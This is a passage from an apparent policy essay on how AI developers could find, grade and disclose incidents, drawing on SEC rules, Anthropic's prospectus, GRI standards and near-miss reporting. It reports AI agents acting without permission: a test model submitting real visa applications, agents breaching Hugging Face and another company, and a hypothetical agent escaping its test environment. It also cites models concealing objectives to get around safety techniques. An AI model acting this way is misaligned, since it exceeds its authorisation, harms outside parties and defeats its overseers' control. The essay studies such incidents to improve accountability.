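Strauss and colleagues believe that the 2023 cybersecurity rule, backed by strong enforcement, has made reports more timely and easier to compare. They want the SEC's AI guidance to follow the model of its 2011 cybersecurity guidance, with concrete examples to discourage boilerplate. But research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' warnings became a poorer guide to later breaches after the 2011 guidance, because companies began to warn about cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. The Form 8-K item that Strauss and colleagues propose therefore seems more promising than the guidance, because a company cannot satisfy it with a general warning. The SEC has so far declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI.

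Lawmakers could also require companies to report harm to people in their financial filings, whether or not investors care. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial reports, according to a 2017 study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. A similar duty for AI developers could specify which incidents to list, so that disclosure would no longer depend on a company's size.

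None of this would apply to companies that stay private. Before 2012, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. In 2012, Congress raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the wealth or income tests for accredited investors. Hundreds of people can also invest through a vehicle that counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want regulators to count the people who invest through these vehicles and to cap how much a company can raise privately. Excluding private companies leaves a large gap. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI because it was private, yet it is linked to more incidents than any company in their data except Alphabet.

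### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic was also private until it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. A company planning such a sale must first file a prospectus on Form S-1 that describes the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore shows how a leading developer handles incidents under the investor test.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that act harmfully without human intervention. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports two further warnings: that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including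 by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, still thought that it played down the danger and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones.

In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026), Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This wording acknowledges past failures rather than presenting them only as a possibility. But it gives no date, number of cases or victim. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' method, the sentence could cover a long list of incidents without describing any of them.

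By contrast, an incident that Anthropic disclosed earlier in October would hardly change the company's value. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a model Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself, along with several other unintended actions by its models. An investor might still care about it as a sign of weak controls, or because of the political reaction, in which the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The episode matters to everyone else because a model acted on a real government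 system without permission.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus mentions harms to others only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to other people. Some of his examples of what the prospectus omits are weak because they didn't involve Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and content moderators in Kenya who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT. His legal argument is better. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and must report periodically on how it has served those people. These reports already give it an occasion to describe its effects on the public, regardless of what they cost the company, but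 Chakravorti notes that its disclosures so far describe its efforts and not the results.

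## Finding and grading harms with GRI's four steps

An AI developer that wanted to publish the harm it does, as well as its efforts to prevent harm, would have to find that harm and judge how serious it is. GRI's standard on material topics sets out four steps for doing this. A company carries out the first three throughout the year as part of its ordinary business, and the fourth when it prepares its report. The year-round work matters for incidents because a developer that looked for harm only once a year could learn of a dangerous fault months after it began hurting people.

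For an AI developer, the steps would look like this:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the context | The developer's activities, its business relationships, and the laws and conditions in the places where it operates | An overview of the business and a full list of the people it could affect | Listing only customers and users |
| 2. Identify impacts | Test results, complaints, legal reviews, news reports, advice from outsiders | A list of actual and potential harms | Waiting for victims to complain |
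| 3. Assess significance | The list of harms, with evidence about how bad and how likely each one is | A grade for each harm | Comparing a harm with the world total instead of with the developer's other harms |
| 4. Prioritise for reporting | The graded harms | A list of material topics and a documented cut-off | Letting a serious incident disappear into a broad topic |

### Whom a developer could harm

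In the first step, an AI developer mostly traces who supplies it and who builds on its models. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which advises companies on finding and dealing with the harm they do, covers three groups of companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power or money, those that design, build or operate AI systems, and those that use AI systems in their own business. A large developer may belong to all three groups. GRI would have it look at every such relationship, including those beyond its immediate suppliers and customers.

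The developer then lists everyone whose interests it affects or could affect. GRI specifically includes people who have no direct relationship with the company and people who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations. The list has to be this wide because a developer that considers only its customers and users would overlook others who might get hurt in a test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that an agent running on its models had gone rogue during a security test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026).

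### Looking for harm

In the second step, the developer looks for harms that have happened or could happen. GRI suggests many sources, including complaints, safety inspections, legal reviews, news reports and outside experts. The OECD adds public databases of AI incidents and court cases. It also notes that two AI systems can be harmless separately but dangerous when they interact, and that some risks, such as theft of a model, arise before release.

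Complaints alone are not enough to find harms, because victims may not know whom to complain to. When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's statement, it had worked out from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know which model the agent used. A patient with kidney damage is even less likely than a specialist AI company to identify the developer. The developer therefore has to search its own records for signs of harm to outsiders.

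No developer can examine every use of a popular model. The OECD notes that a company behind a general-purpose system may be linked to harms through hundreds or thousands of business relationships. The OECD and GRI advise such a company to begin with the general areas where serious harm is most likely. A developer might start with medical advice, hiring and agents that can act on outside systems, and leave recipe suggestions for later.

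A developer would have to draw up much of its list of potential harms itself, because GRI has no list of likely material topics for the AI industry. The OECD deliberately avoided a fixed list of risks so that its guidance would not go out of date. OECD Watch's *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the omission "a serious gap". The criticism is fair, because without an agreed list a developer can overlook a whole category of harm and nobody can point to a listed item it skipped. The guidance does, however, collect examples of high-risk uses from existing frameworks, including policing, access to public services, and companionship for vulnerable people.

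### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

GRI distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in a harm and expects the company to look for all of them.

A company causes a harm if its own activities are enough to bring it about. The Hugging Face breach fits this description, since OpenAI was running the test and its agent carried out the attack. A company can also cause harm by failing to act, for instance by not containing an agent it knows may try to reach outside systems.

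A company contributes to a harm if it leads, helps or encourages someone else to cause it, or if its activities combine with another company's to cause it. Suppose a software company used a developer's model to build the hypothetical hospital system that suggested ten times the right dose. If the developer knew that the model often misplaced decimal points but still promoted it for clinical use, it very probably contributed to the patient's injury. The OECD counts only substantial contributions. In one of its examples, a company contributes to harm by selling worker-monitoring software without sufficient safeguards to an employer whose record makes abuse likely. The seller does not contribute when a university obtains the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave the seller reason to expect abuse.

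A company is directly linked to a harm it neither caused nor contributed to if a business relationship connects the harm to its products, services or operations. Misuse by a customer can fall into this category. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide from an organisation that assesses companies' effects on human rights, gives an example in which bad actors get around a chatbot's robust protections and use the chatbot to create disinformation campaigns, so the developer is directly linked to the harm.

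Whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it depends partly on the quality of the company's precautions. According to BSR, a company that knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing may move from being linked to contributing. If the chatbot's developer learned about the disinformation campaigns and left the loophole open for six months, it could no longer say it was only linked to them.

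A company should help to put right a harm it causes or contributes to, but has no such responsibility for a harm it is only linked to, so developers have an incentive to describe their involvement as a link. However, the type of involvement does not change the severity of a harm, such as a fraud that costs a pensioner her savings. GRI's procedure therefore covers frauds that the investor test tends to miss. Once a topic is material, the company must also report whether it is involved through its own activities or through its business relationships.

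### Scale, scope and irremediable character

In the third step, the developer grades each harm. GRI judges severity by three characteristics, and the OECD gives AI examples of each:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is. Someone uses AI to generate explicit images of a person and blackmails her with them.
- **Scope** is how widespread the harm is. A biased system used in government welfare services leads to thousands of families losing financial aid.
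- **Irremediable character** is how hard it is to put the harm right. A chatbot recommends that a user harm himself or others.

Any one of these characteristics is enough to make a harm severe, so the blackmail is severe because of its scale, even though it has only one victim. A developer that averaged the three could give it a middling grade because so few people were involved. GRI notes that the characteristics tend to go together, since a graver or more widespread harm is often harder to repair. The welfare families could receive their missing payments later, but a family that had lost its home in the meantime would need much more than the money.

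The Hugging Face breach is harder to grade. The agent gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but when it published its account, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data. It replaced the credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The scale was fairly serious, because GRI lets a company treat a harm as graver if it involves breaking the law, and unauthorised access to computers is generally illegal. The scope was narrow unless the breach had affected customers' data. Hugging Face could repair most of the damage, although replacing credentials does not undo any copying of data. On these facts, the harm was probably less severe than the hypothetical dosing incident.

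GRI asks a company to compare each harm with the other harms it causes, not with the worldwide total. In GRI's example, almost any company's greenhouse gas emissions look insignificant next to the global total. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing its 12 hospital cases with all the medication errors in a country.

GRI's rule against offsetting bad effects with good ones applies here. In its example, a renewable energy project brings power to poor communities but displaces indigenous people from their land without their consent, and the company still has to address the displacement. Likewise, the 12 hospital cases would count in full even if the chatbot gave a million people sound medical advice. Benefits have no bearing on whether the public should learn that people were hurt, though they matter when a developer decides whether to keep offering medical advice, and the OECD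 suggests weighing them when choosing how to reduce a risk.

### Actual and potential harm

The developer grades an actual harm by severity alone, so it cannot give the dosing incident a lower grade for resulting from a rare combination of errors. It grades a potential harm by both severity and likelihood, and can express the likelihood in words, as a probability, or as a frequency such as once every three years.

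If a potential harm would violate human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood. GRI gives the example of a nuclear power company that prioritises the loss of life a natural disaster could cause at its plant, even though other incidents are more likely. Similarly, an AI developer would rank the possibility that its model helps someone build a biological weapon above a milder but much more likely harm. The rule covers many AI harms because it applies to every human right, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. For other potential harms, such as damage to the environment, GRI lets a company choose whether to put severity first.

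The OECD is less definite. It expects a company to consider both unlikely catastrophes and likely minor harms, and to have a process for responding to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". A developer therefore has more room to concentrate on frequent small faults, which are easier to measure and fix.

Near misses are hard to classify as either actual or potential harm. The hypothetical agent that got into forbidden systems did little or no actual harm, but the event was evidence that a worse one was possible. If the developer then fixed the fault, it could argue that the potential harm had become unlikely and leave the event out of its report. A disclosure rule meant to cover near misses would have to prevent this, for example by grading the potential harm as it was before the fix.

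### Unknown likelihoods

AI developers often lack the kind of record that lets a company with decades of operating oil tankers estimate how often they spill. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented". An estimate made from past cases a week earlier would have put the likelihood of such an event close to zero. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Two disclosures in about two weeks are too few to give a reliable frequency, but they suggest that the earlier estimate was badly wrong.

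Past incidents are a poor guide partly because the models keep changing. An agent that could not break into another company's systems last year may be able to do so now. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* adds that developers often don't know what people will use a general-purpose model for when they build it. BSR found that analyzing likelihood was less informative for the whole industry than for a specific product, though it was still certain that bad actors would try to exploit these systems.

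The rule that severity takes precedence helps here, because a developer can recognise that a harm would be catastrophic without knowing how probable it is. But people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any AI system, and a report that took all of them seriously would be useless. A developer could limit the list to harms that the incident has shown to be possible, given what the model did and what access it had. After the Hugging Face breach, it would be reasonable to consider a similar intrusion into a hospital's network, but the breach gave no new reason to think that the model could design a virus.

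### Harm spread thinly over many users

Scope causes a different problem. BSR observes that generative AI has so many users that the scope of a potential harm "is almost always likely to be very large". If any one characteristic can make a harm severe, then almost every fault in a popular model counts as severe, and the grading no longer separates serious harms from trivial ones.

Part of the answer is to count the people harmed instead of the people exposed. In the dosing incident, millions of people may have used the chatbot, but the developer should enter the 300 people harmed as the scope. This works for actual harms if the developer can find the victims, but less well for potential harms, where the number exposed may be the only figure available.

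Even an accurate count does not settle how to treat small harms. Suppose a faulty shopping assistant costs 20 million users 50 cents each. The total loss is $10 million, but no user is gravely harmed and hardly anyone will complain. GRI has no formula for weighing this against one ruined life, and it accepts that grading may need subjective judgement. Adding up financial losses at least gives a meaningful total, but adding up other kinds of harm may not. If a chatbot gave slightly slanted answers about an election, each reader might barely notice, and the damage would lie in the combined effect on the vote. A developer that graded the harm to each user separately would miss that effect, and its impact test would repeat the investor test's biggest failure, which is overlooking harms to society.

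### Faults that recur in every copy

When a developer sells access to a model, thousands of products may run on identical copies of it, so a fault that injures one person is present in all of them, even if it shows up only occasionally. If, in testing, the model recommends a dangerous dose once in a million answers about doses, and people ask it 10 million such questions a month, about 10 people a month will receive dangerous advice.

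GRI suggests that companies say whether a harm is systemic, like child labour in a supply chain, or an individual incident, like an oil spill. The first known injury caused by a model can be both, because it is a single event with one victim and it reveals a fault that will probably injure others. A developer could therefore make two entries. One would record the injury as an actual harm and grade it by severity alone. The other would record the likely repetitions as a potential harm and remain open until the developer had fixed the model. If the developer made only one entry, it might conclude that one moderate injury did not matter much, even though the same fault was operating in thousands of other products.

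A developer may not be able to fix the fault in every copy of a model. BSR notes that once people have downloaded an open model, its developer has even less ability to know how they use it or to add protections. The potential harm then remains likely for as long as people run the old copies, which is a reason to tell the public about the fault even if the first injury was minor.

### From graded harms to a published list

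In the fourth step, the company ranks its harms, groups them into topics and chooses a cut-off. GRI advises it to test the result with experts and likely readers, seek its board's approval and have outside assurers check it. This outside testing would matter more for an AI developer than for an oil company, because GRI has no list for the AI industry to compare the result against.

Grouping makes reports easier to read but can hide incidents. Even for a material topic, GRI doesn't require a company to list every harm or describe the harms in detail. It accepts "a high-level overview". A developer that ranked the dosing incident near the top could still write only that its chatbots sometimes give inaccurate medical information. A rule for disclosing incidents would have to apply the cut-off to each event instead of to groups, or at least require a separate account of every event above the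 cut-off.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July for companies to test, suggests that companies explain how they prioritise their AI-related impacts. It names GRI's three characteristics, scope, scale and remediability, and gives them almost the same meanings. It defines remediability as whether people or the environment "can be restored to their prior state". Partnership on AI also wants companies to consider harms throughout the value chain, including those from their customers' use of AI.

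The draft leaves out the rules that make GRI's criteria strict, which are that one characteristic is enough to make a harm severe and that severity takes precedence for human rights. It says instead that prioritisation "may include" the three characteristics, along with likelihood and risk tolerance (how much risk a company is willing to accept). BSR rejects risk tolerance where human rights are at stake, because companies use it to justify doing little or nothing about a risk. Risk tolerance would be an equally bad basis for disclosure, since the developers most willing to accept risk would have the least to report.

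Partnership on AI kept the draft flexible because it did not want to create a new reporting standard or a new definition of materiality, and because it was writing for companies in every industry that uses AI. Its announcement, *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, makes clear that the recommendations are largely about helping investors, although other readers should benefit too. The draft lists incident reports among the possible measures of a company's impacts, but it also treats them as a separate kind of document, mainly for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. It rates their usefulness to investors and civil society groups as limited.

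The draft asks companies, "What thresholds trigger Board attention, executive intervention, or public disclosure?" but doesn't propose any itself. A developer could truthfully answer that it publishes an incident only when someone dies, or only when the press already knows. Readers would then at least know the threshold and could argue for a lower one.

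## Setting the threshold for a single incident

Under GRI's procedure, each company chooses its own cut-off for the year's topics, so the procedure does not resolve Partnership on AI's question about thresholds. A developer whose chatbot's advice has just put someone in hospital has to decide instead whether to disclose a single incident, and to do so quickly, because other users may be asking for the same advice.

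### An annual ranking and an urgent decision

GRI's ranking has to wait until the company prepares its report, but rules on cyber incidents require much faster reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists several American deadlines. Banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours, and federally insured credit unions within 72 hours. A 2022 law gives providers of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report substantial incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. These reports go to authorities, and a public account could reasonably take longer. Still, no developer could meet such a deadline by ranking the year's incidents, because most of them may not have happened yet.

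The cut-off is also relative, since GRI has each company compare its impacts with one another. That works better for an annual report, which should show readers the company's worst effects, than for a decision about a single injury.

GRI also wants the procedure to be replicable and consistent from one period to the next. A developer could meet that standard for incidents by writing a rule in advance that staff could apply to any event on the day they learn of it. GRI has recently drafted something close to such a rule for accidents.

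### GRI's draft standard on critical incidents

In March, GRI (2026) published a draft standard on critical incidents, which it describes as emergencies and accidents "characterized by a low likelihood and severe impact". The project began as a revision of GRI's disclosure on significant spills, but the draft also covers events such as plane crashes and collapsing mines because GRI's standards board had noted that critical incidents need not cause pollution. The draft lists malfunctioning equipment and computer hacks among the human causes, and one of its examples is a cyberattack on a data centre that disrupts hospitals. An AI failure that disrupted hospitals would already fit the draft's description.

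Two of the draft's four disclosures deal directly with thresholds. Disclosure CI-1 requires a company to describe how it identifies incidents and decides which ones are critical. The guidance says a company can do this with "predefined criteria or thresholds", and suggests measures such as the number of lives lost, the number of people injured or sick, the financial losses of people forced from their homes, and the months needed to restore a damaged area. A company that followed this advice would decide what counts as critical before it knew which incidents it would have to report.

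Under CI-3, the company reports the total number of critical incidents and, for each one, the type and location, the impacts, what it did to repair them, the causes, and the lessons it learned. It also names any critical controls that failed, meaning safeguards whose failure greatly increases the risk even if the other safeguards work, and lists the documents it used to classify the incident as critical. For the hypothetical dosing incident, the developer would have to report the 300 people harmed and explain, for example, that a filter meant to block advice about doses had stopped working, which is far more than GRI's existing rules require.

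The draft has several weaknesses as a model for AI incidents:

- It does not say how many deaths or injuries make an incident critical. It only asks companies to report their criteria and to say whether these come from laws or recognised standards.
- A company has to use the standard only if it has already decided that critical incidents are a material topic, so the relative ranking still comes first.
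- CI-3 covers incidents at the company's own sites. For incidents elsewhere in the value chain, the guidance recommends only a count. An oil spill usually happens at a site, but a chatbot can injure people wherever they use it, so a developer could argue that the dosing incident belongs in the count.
- Some of the suggested criteria, such as legal fees and penalties, measure the cost to the company and not the harm to anyone else.
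- The draft sets no deadline for telling the public about an incident, although companies must describe how they communicate before, during and after one.

The words "low likelihood" could also exclude harms that happen regularly. They suit an event like a dam failure, but a fault in a widely used model may predictably injure a few people every month. A developer could then say that the injuries were too likely to be critical incidents.

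In its comments on the draft, EFRAG (2026) noted that GRI had neither defined critical incidents in its glossary nor specified thresholds, and that some critical incidents might not pass the cut-off in GRI's fourth step. It suggested that GRI clarify that critical incidents are those that pass. This would make the standards consistent, but a company could then leave a fatal accident out of its report because it had caused worse harm elsewhere. GRI could instead make them consistent by treating every incident that meets the predefined criteria as material.

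The draft barely covers near misses. It mentions procedures for reporting them as one example of a preventive measure, and CI-3 covers only critical incidents that happened. According to GRI's *GSSB summary of the virtual call held on 19 March 2026* (2026), the standards board discussed making sure that the guidance adequately reflects near misses, but companies do not have to comply with guidance.

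GRI has not yet adopted the draft, and the wording could still change. The comment period closed on 8 June 2026. GRI's *Topic Standard Project for Pollution* schedules revision until December 2026 and board approval for May 2027, while GRI's *Schedule of Standards projects* puts approval in the first quarter of 2027. Until GRI adopts it, the draft has no force even for companies that follow GRI's standards.

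### Scoring three incidents

GRI doesn't set the numbers, so a developer or regulator would have to choose both a cut-off and a formula for comparing incidents with it. The formula can matter more than the cut-off. In the example below, a developer scores three invented incidents from 0 to 5 on each of GRI's three characteristics of severity. Neither the scores nor the cut-offs come from any standard.

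In the first incident, a chatbot gives wrong billing information to two million users, who lose little and can easily get a correction. In the second, bad advice puts one user in hospital with injuries that may not fully heal. In the third, an agent escapes from its test environment and damages a few internal files before staff shut it down and restore them. If the agent had reached outside networks, it could have done grave and widespread harm. Staff estimate the likelihood of that harm at 2%.

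| Incident | Scale | Scope | Irremediable character | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Billing error | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B. Hospital case | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| C. Agent escape, actual harm | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C. Agent escape, potential harm | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 5 |

The developer could add up the three scores, use only the highest one, or calculate an expected value by multiplying the sum by the likelihood. Actual harm has already happened, so its likelihood is 100% and its expected value equals the sum of its scores. The potential harm from the escape has an expected value of 13 × 0.02 = 0.26.

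| Disclose if... | Billing error | Hospital case | Agent escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum for actual harm is at least 8 | No | Yes | No |
| the sum for actual or potential harm is at least 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| any score for actual or potential harm is 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| any score for actual or potential harm is at least 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the expected value is at least 8 | No | Yes | No |

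All five rules require the developer to disclose the hospital case. Whether a rule requires disclosure of the escape depends on whether it counts potential harm and whether it discounts that harm for being unlikely. A developer could avoid disclosing the escape without falsifying any score by choosing expected value as its formula, which sounds like the most rigorous option.

Adding up the scores can leave out even serious actual harm. If the hospital patient seemed likely to recover fully, staff might score the irremediable character of the injury as 1 instead of 4. The sum would then fall to 7, below the cut-off, although the patient had been seriously hurt. A rule based on the highest score avoids this and is closer to GRI's view that any one characteristic can make a harm severe, but its results depend heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 4 would require disclosure of the billing error,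 and a popular product could produce many such errors. A cut-off of 5 would miss an incident that scored 4 on all three characteristics, which looks worse than many incidents with a single 5. A developer could cover both kinds of incident by disclosing any with a score of 5 or a sum of at least 10.

A more basic problem is that expected value excludes almost every near miss in advance, however terrible the outcome might have been. The worst potential harm on this scale has a sum of 15, so it would need a likelihood of more than 53% to reach a cut-off of 8. Raising the escape's estimated likelihood from 2% to 10% would increase its expected value only to 1.3.

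Multiplying likelihood by these scores can mislead because the scores are ranks, not quantities. The billing error affected two million people and has a scope of 4, while the hospital case affected one person and has a scope of 1, so a two-million-fold difference in people becomes a fourfold difference in scores. Suppose that the escape could also have affected two million people and that one in a thousand of them would have come to serious harm. At a likelihood of 2%, the expected number of serious injuries is 40, compared with one in the hospital case. By that measure the escape is by far the more important incident, even though its expected score is very low. Expected value can be a sensible measure, but only if the developer multiplies the likelihood by an estimate of the harm itself. For a new kind of AI failure, the estimates of both likelihood and harm may be little better than guesses.

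### The same injury in a worse year

All the rules above use a fixed cut-off. Suppose the developer instead follows GRI more closely and publishes its three worst incidents of the year, ranked by the sum of their actual harm. If it has only the three incidents in the example, it publishes them all, and the hospital case ranks first. If three more incidents then occur, each with a sum of 11 or more, the hospital case falls to fourth and is not published, although the harm to the patient has not changed.

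A relative cut-off is therefore most lenient when a developer has done the most harm. It also requires too much disclosure in a good year, when the escape would make the list with an actual harm of only 4 points. A developer with 30 serious incidents would publish no more incidents than a developer with three trivial ones. Publishing a fixed share of incidents, such as the worst tenth, wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer could shift the cut-off by recording more trivial faults.

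If the hospital case happens in February, the developer also can't know its final rank until the year ends. It could publish any incident that is among the three worst so far that year, but then an injury in January would be much more likely to become public than the same injury in December.

GRI allows a company to list more than three, and a conscientious developer could do so, but the ranking itself does not require it. Ranking is still useful for deciding which faults to fix first, where the developer does have to choose.

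### Fixed floors

The simplest remedy is an absolute floor, a level of harm that always triggers disclosure. If the floor included any death or hospital admission that the developer had good reason to connect to its system, the hospital case would qualify in any year and at a company of any size. Staff could apply the rule without scoring anything. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting in other safety-critical industries also generally applies to severe harm, such as death or serious injury. For example, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions.

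Mandatory reporting seems to bring many more incidents to light. According to Dixon and Frase, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in health care between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the voluntary system covered events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may be a narrower category. But a ratio of more than 60 to 1 is hard to explain by definitions alone.

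Car crashes show a similar pattern. American regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 they ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. Investigating a crash takes far more work than recording one, and more of these cars were on the road by then, so the order cannot account for the whole increase, but Dixon and Frase think it probably contributed.

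More reports are useful only if they reduce harm, and the evidence that they do is weaker. New York used its data to write new procedures against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop that small could be due to chance. A more persuasive study, cited by Wei and Heim, looked at states that made companies tell the attorney general about data breaches. It found that this duty cut identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies took more care.

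The same study shows that the exact wording of a floor matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. An AI rule that exempted incidents in "test environments" could fail in the same way, because an agent that escapes from a test can do real damage.

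Vague wording is no better. When American regulators left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or said that the faults had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for those same faults. A duty to disclose "significant" AI incidents would invite the same responses. A list of specific outcomes leaves less to argue about, but it can omit harms nobody has thought of, so it also needs a general clause. The scoring rule could be that clause, covering any incident with a score of 5 that is not on the list.

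A floor also needs a rule for harms that occur many times. If a chatbot had a billion users and contributed to one hospital admission a year for every 10 million of them, the developer would have 100 cases a year to disclose, or about two a week. It could combine cases with the same cause into one disclosure and update the count. Combining cases could also bring in harms that are too small to disclose individually. The American government's definition of a significant cyber incident, which Dixon and Frase quote, includes a group of related incidents that are significant only when taken together. A similar clause could cover a billing error that recurred every month until the losses were large.

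A developer can't apply a threshold to an injury it never hears about. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. When a hospital buys software from a company that built it on someone else's model, the software company will probably hear about a mistake first. The floor should therefore apply to that company too, or the company should at least have to tell the developer. Dixon and Frase would add voluntary reporting and a channel for the public, which can pick up incidents that fall outside the mandatory rules.

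### Near misses need their own trigger

A minimum threshold based on deaths and injuries would exclude the agent escape. Yet near misses provide much of the evidence about what could go wrong because they are so common. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio. If it did, a developer with 10 harmful incidents a year could have as many as 3,000 near misses, and publishing them all would make the 10 harmful incidents hard to find.

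A rule for near misses therefore has to select a few of them without relying on a likelihood the developer can't estimate well. It could use the event itself as the trigger. Wei and Heim note that some industries define reportable incidents by how a system behaved or which procedure someone violated, rather than by the outcome. For AI, the triggers could include an agent leaving its test environment, gaining unauthorized access, or disabling a safeguard. The agent escape would qualify at once, whether the likelihood of disaster was 2% or 0.2%.

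Such a trigger would also stop a developer from repairing the fault and then arguing that the danger had passed, because the rule would depend on whether the agent got out. But it would also cover harmless cases, such as an agent that opened the wrong internal folder because someone had set its permissions carelessly. A regulator could limit the rule to cases where the agent had the ability and access to cause serious harm. That would require some judgement again, but staff can check an agent's access more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

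Whether developers would comply is less certain. Wei and Heim report a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since nobody was hurt. This principle has worked well in American aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system that removes reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

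But a railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 American railway companies, and some of those withdrew because they thought it didn't work. AI developers may resemble the railways more than the airlines. They compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost none of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. It is safer to make reporting compulsory for a short list of dangerous near misses and leave the rest to a voluntary system. A developer would then be penalised for hiding an escape but not for reporting one.

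### A lower threshold for authorities than for the public

A regulator can promise not to fine a developer for reporting an escape, but it can't protect the developer from the reactions of journalists, customers and investors if the report is published. A confidential report to an authority largely avoids this problem, so it can have a much lower threshold.

For confidential reports, it is usually better to ask for too much than too little, since a trivial report wastes only some of an official's time. But Wei and Heim warn that a very low threshold can swamp a system with reports of doubtful value. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlap. To avoid the added burden of duplicate reports, an AI developer should be able to send one report to one place.

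The threshold for publishing an incident should generally be higher, because trivial disclosures distract readers from serious ones, but it should be low where users could act on the information. If the chatbot in the hospital case were still giving the same advice, the public would need to know immediately, even if the first patient had recovered.

Other industries already filter reports in stages. American reports of pesticide poisoning pass from local systems to state and national ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national incident system before it can join the international one. The lower levels can record minor events and pass on only those from which others could learn. For AI, the first level could be the developer's own log of every fault that staff or users noticed, the second the authority, and the third the public.

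Under such an arrangement, the three incidents in the example would follow different routes:

| Incident | Report to the authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Billing error | Yes, because it affected so many people | Not required, but the developer tells the affected users |
| Hospital case | Yes, within days | Yes, because it passes the floor for serious injury |
| Agent escape | Yes, within days, because the agent left its test environment | A short notice once the developer has closed the escape route |

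The developer could send its first report before it knows everything. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents, companies could report shortly after discovery and add the details and the results of their investigation later. Early facts can be incomplete, as they were in Hugging Face's account of the July breach. Publication could work the same way. A first notice about the hospital case could warn users not to rely on the chatbot for doses, and a later one could explain the cause, the safeguard that failed and the repair, much as CI-3 would require.

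The escape is the hardest of the three to place. Requiring a public notice gives the developer some reason to hide the escape, but keeping it confidential would leave the public unaware of what may be the year's most serious warning. As a compromise, the authority could regularly publish totals and general lessons from all near misses without naming anyone, as the aviation system does with its safety hazards. It would require a named notice only where the potential harm was extreme. Some developers might still conceal an escape to avoid the publicity, but they would have to conceal it from the authority too and risk the penalty for failing to report.

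## When the people affected cannot be consulted

Staff who score an incident are usually judging harm to other people. Sustainability reporting therefore has companies consult the people they affect. This is often impossible with AI incidents, because many of the people affected don't know about the incident and some have never used the system.

### How companies consult

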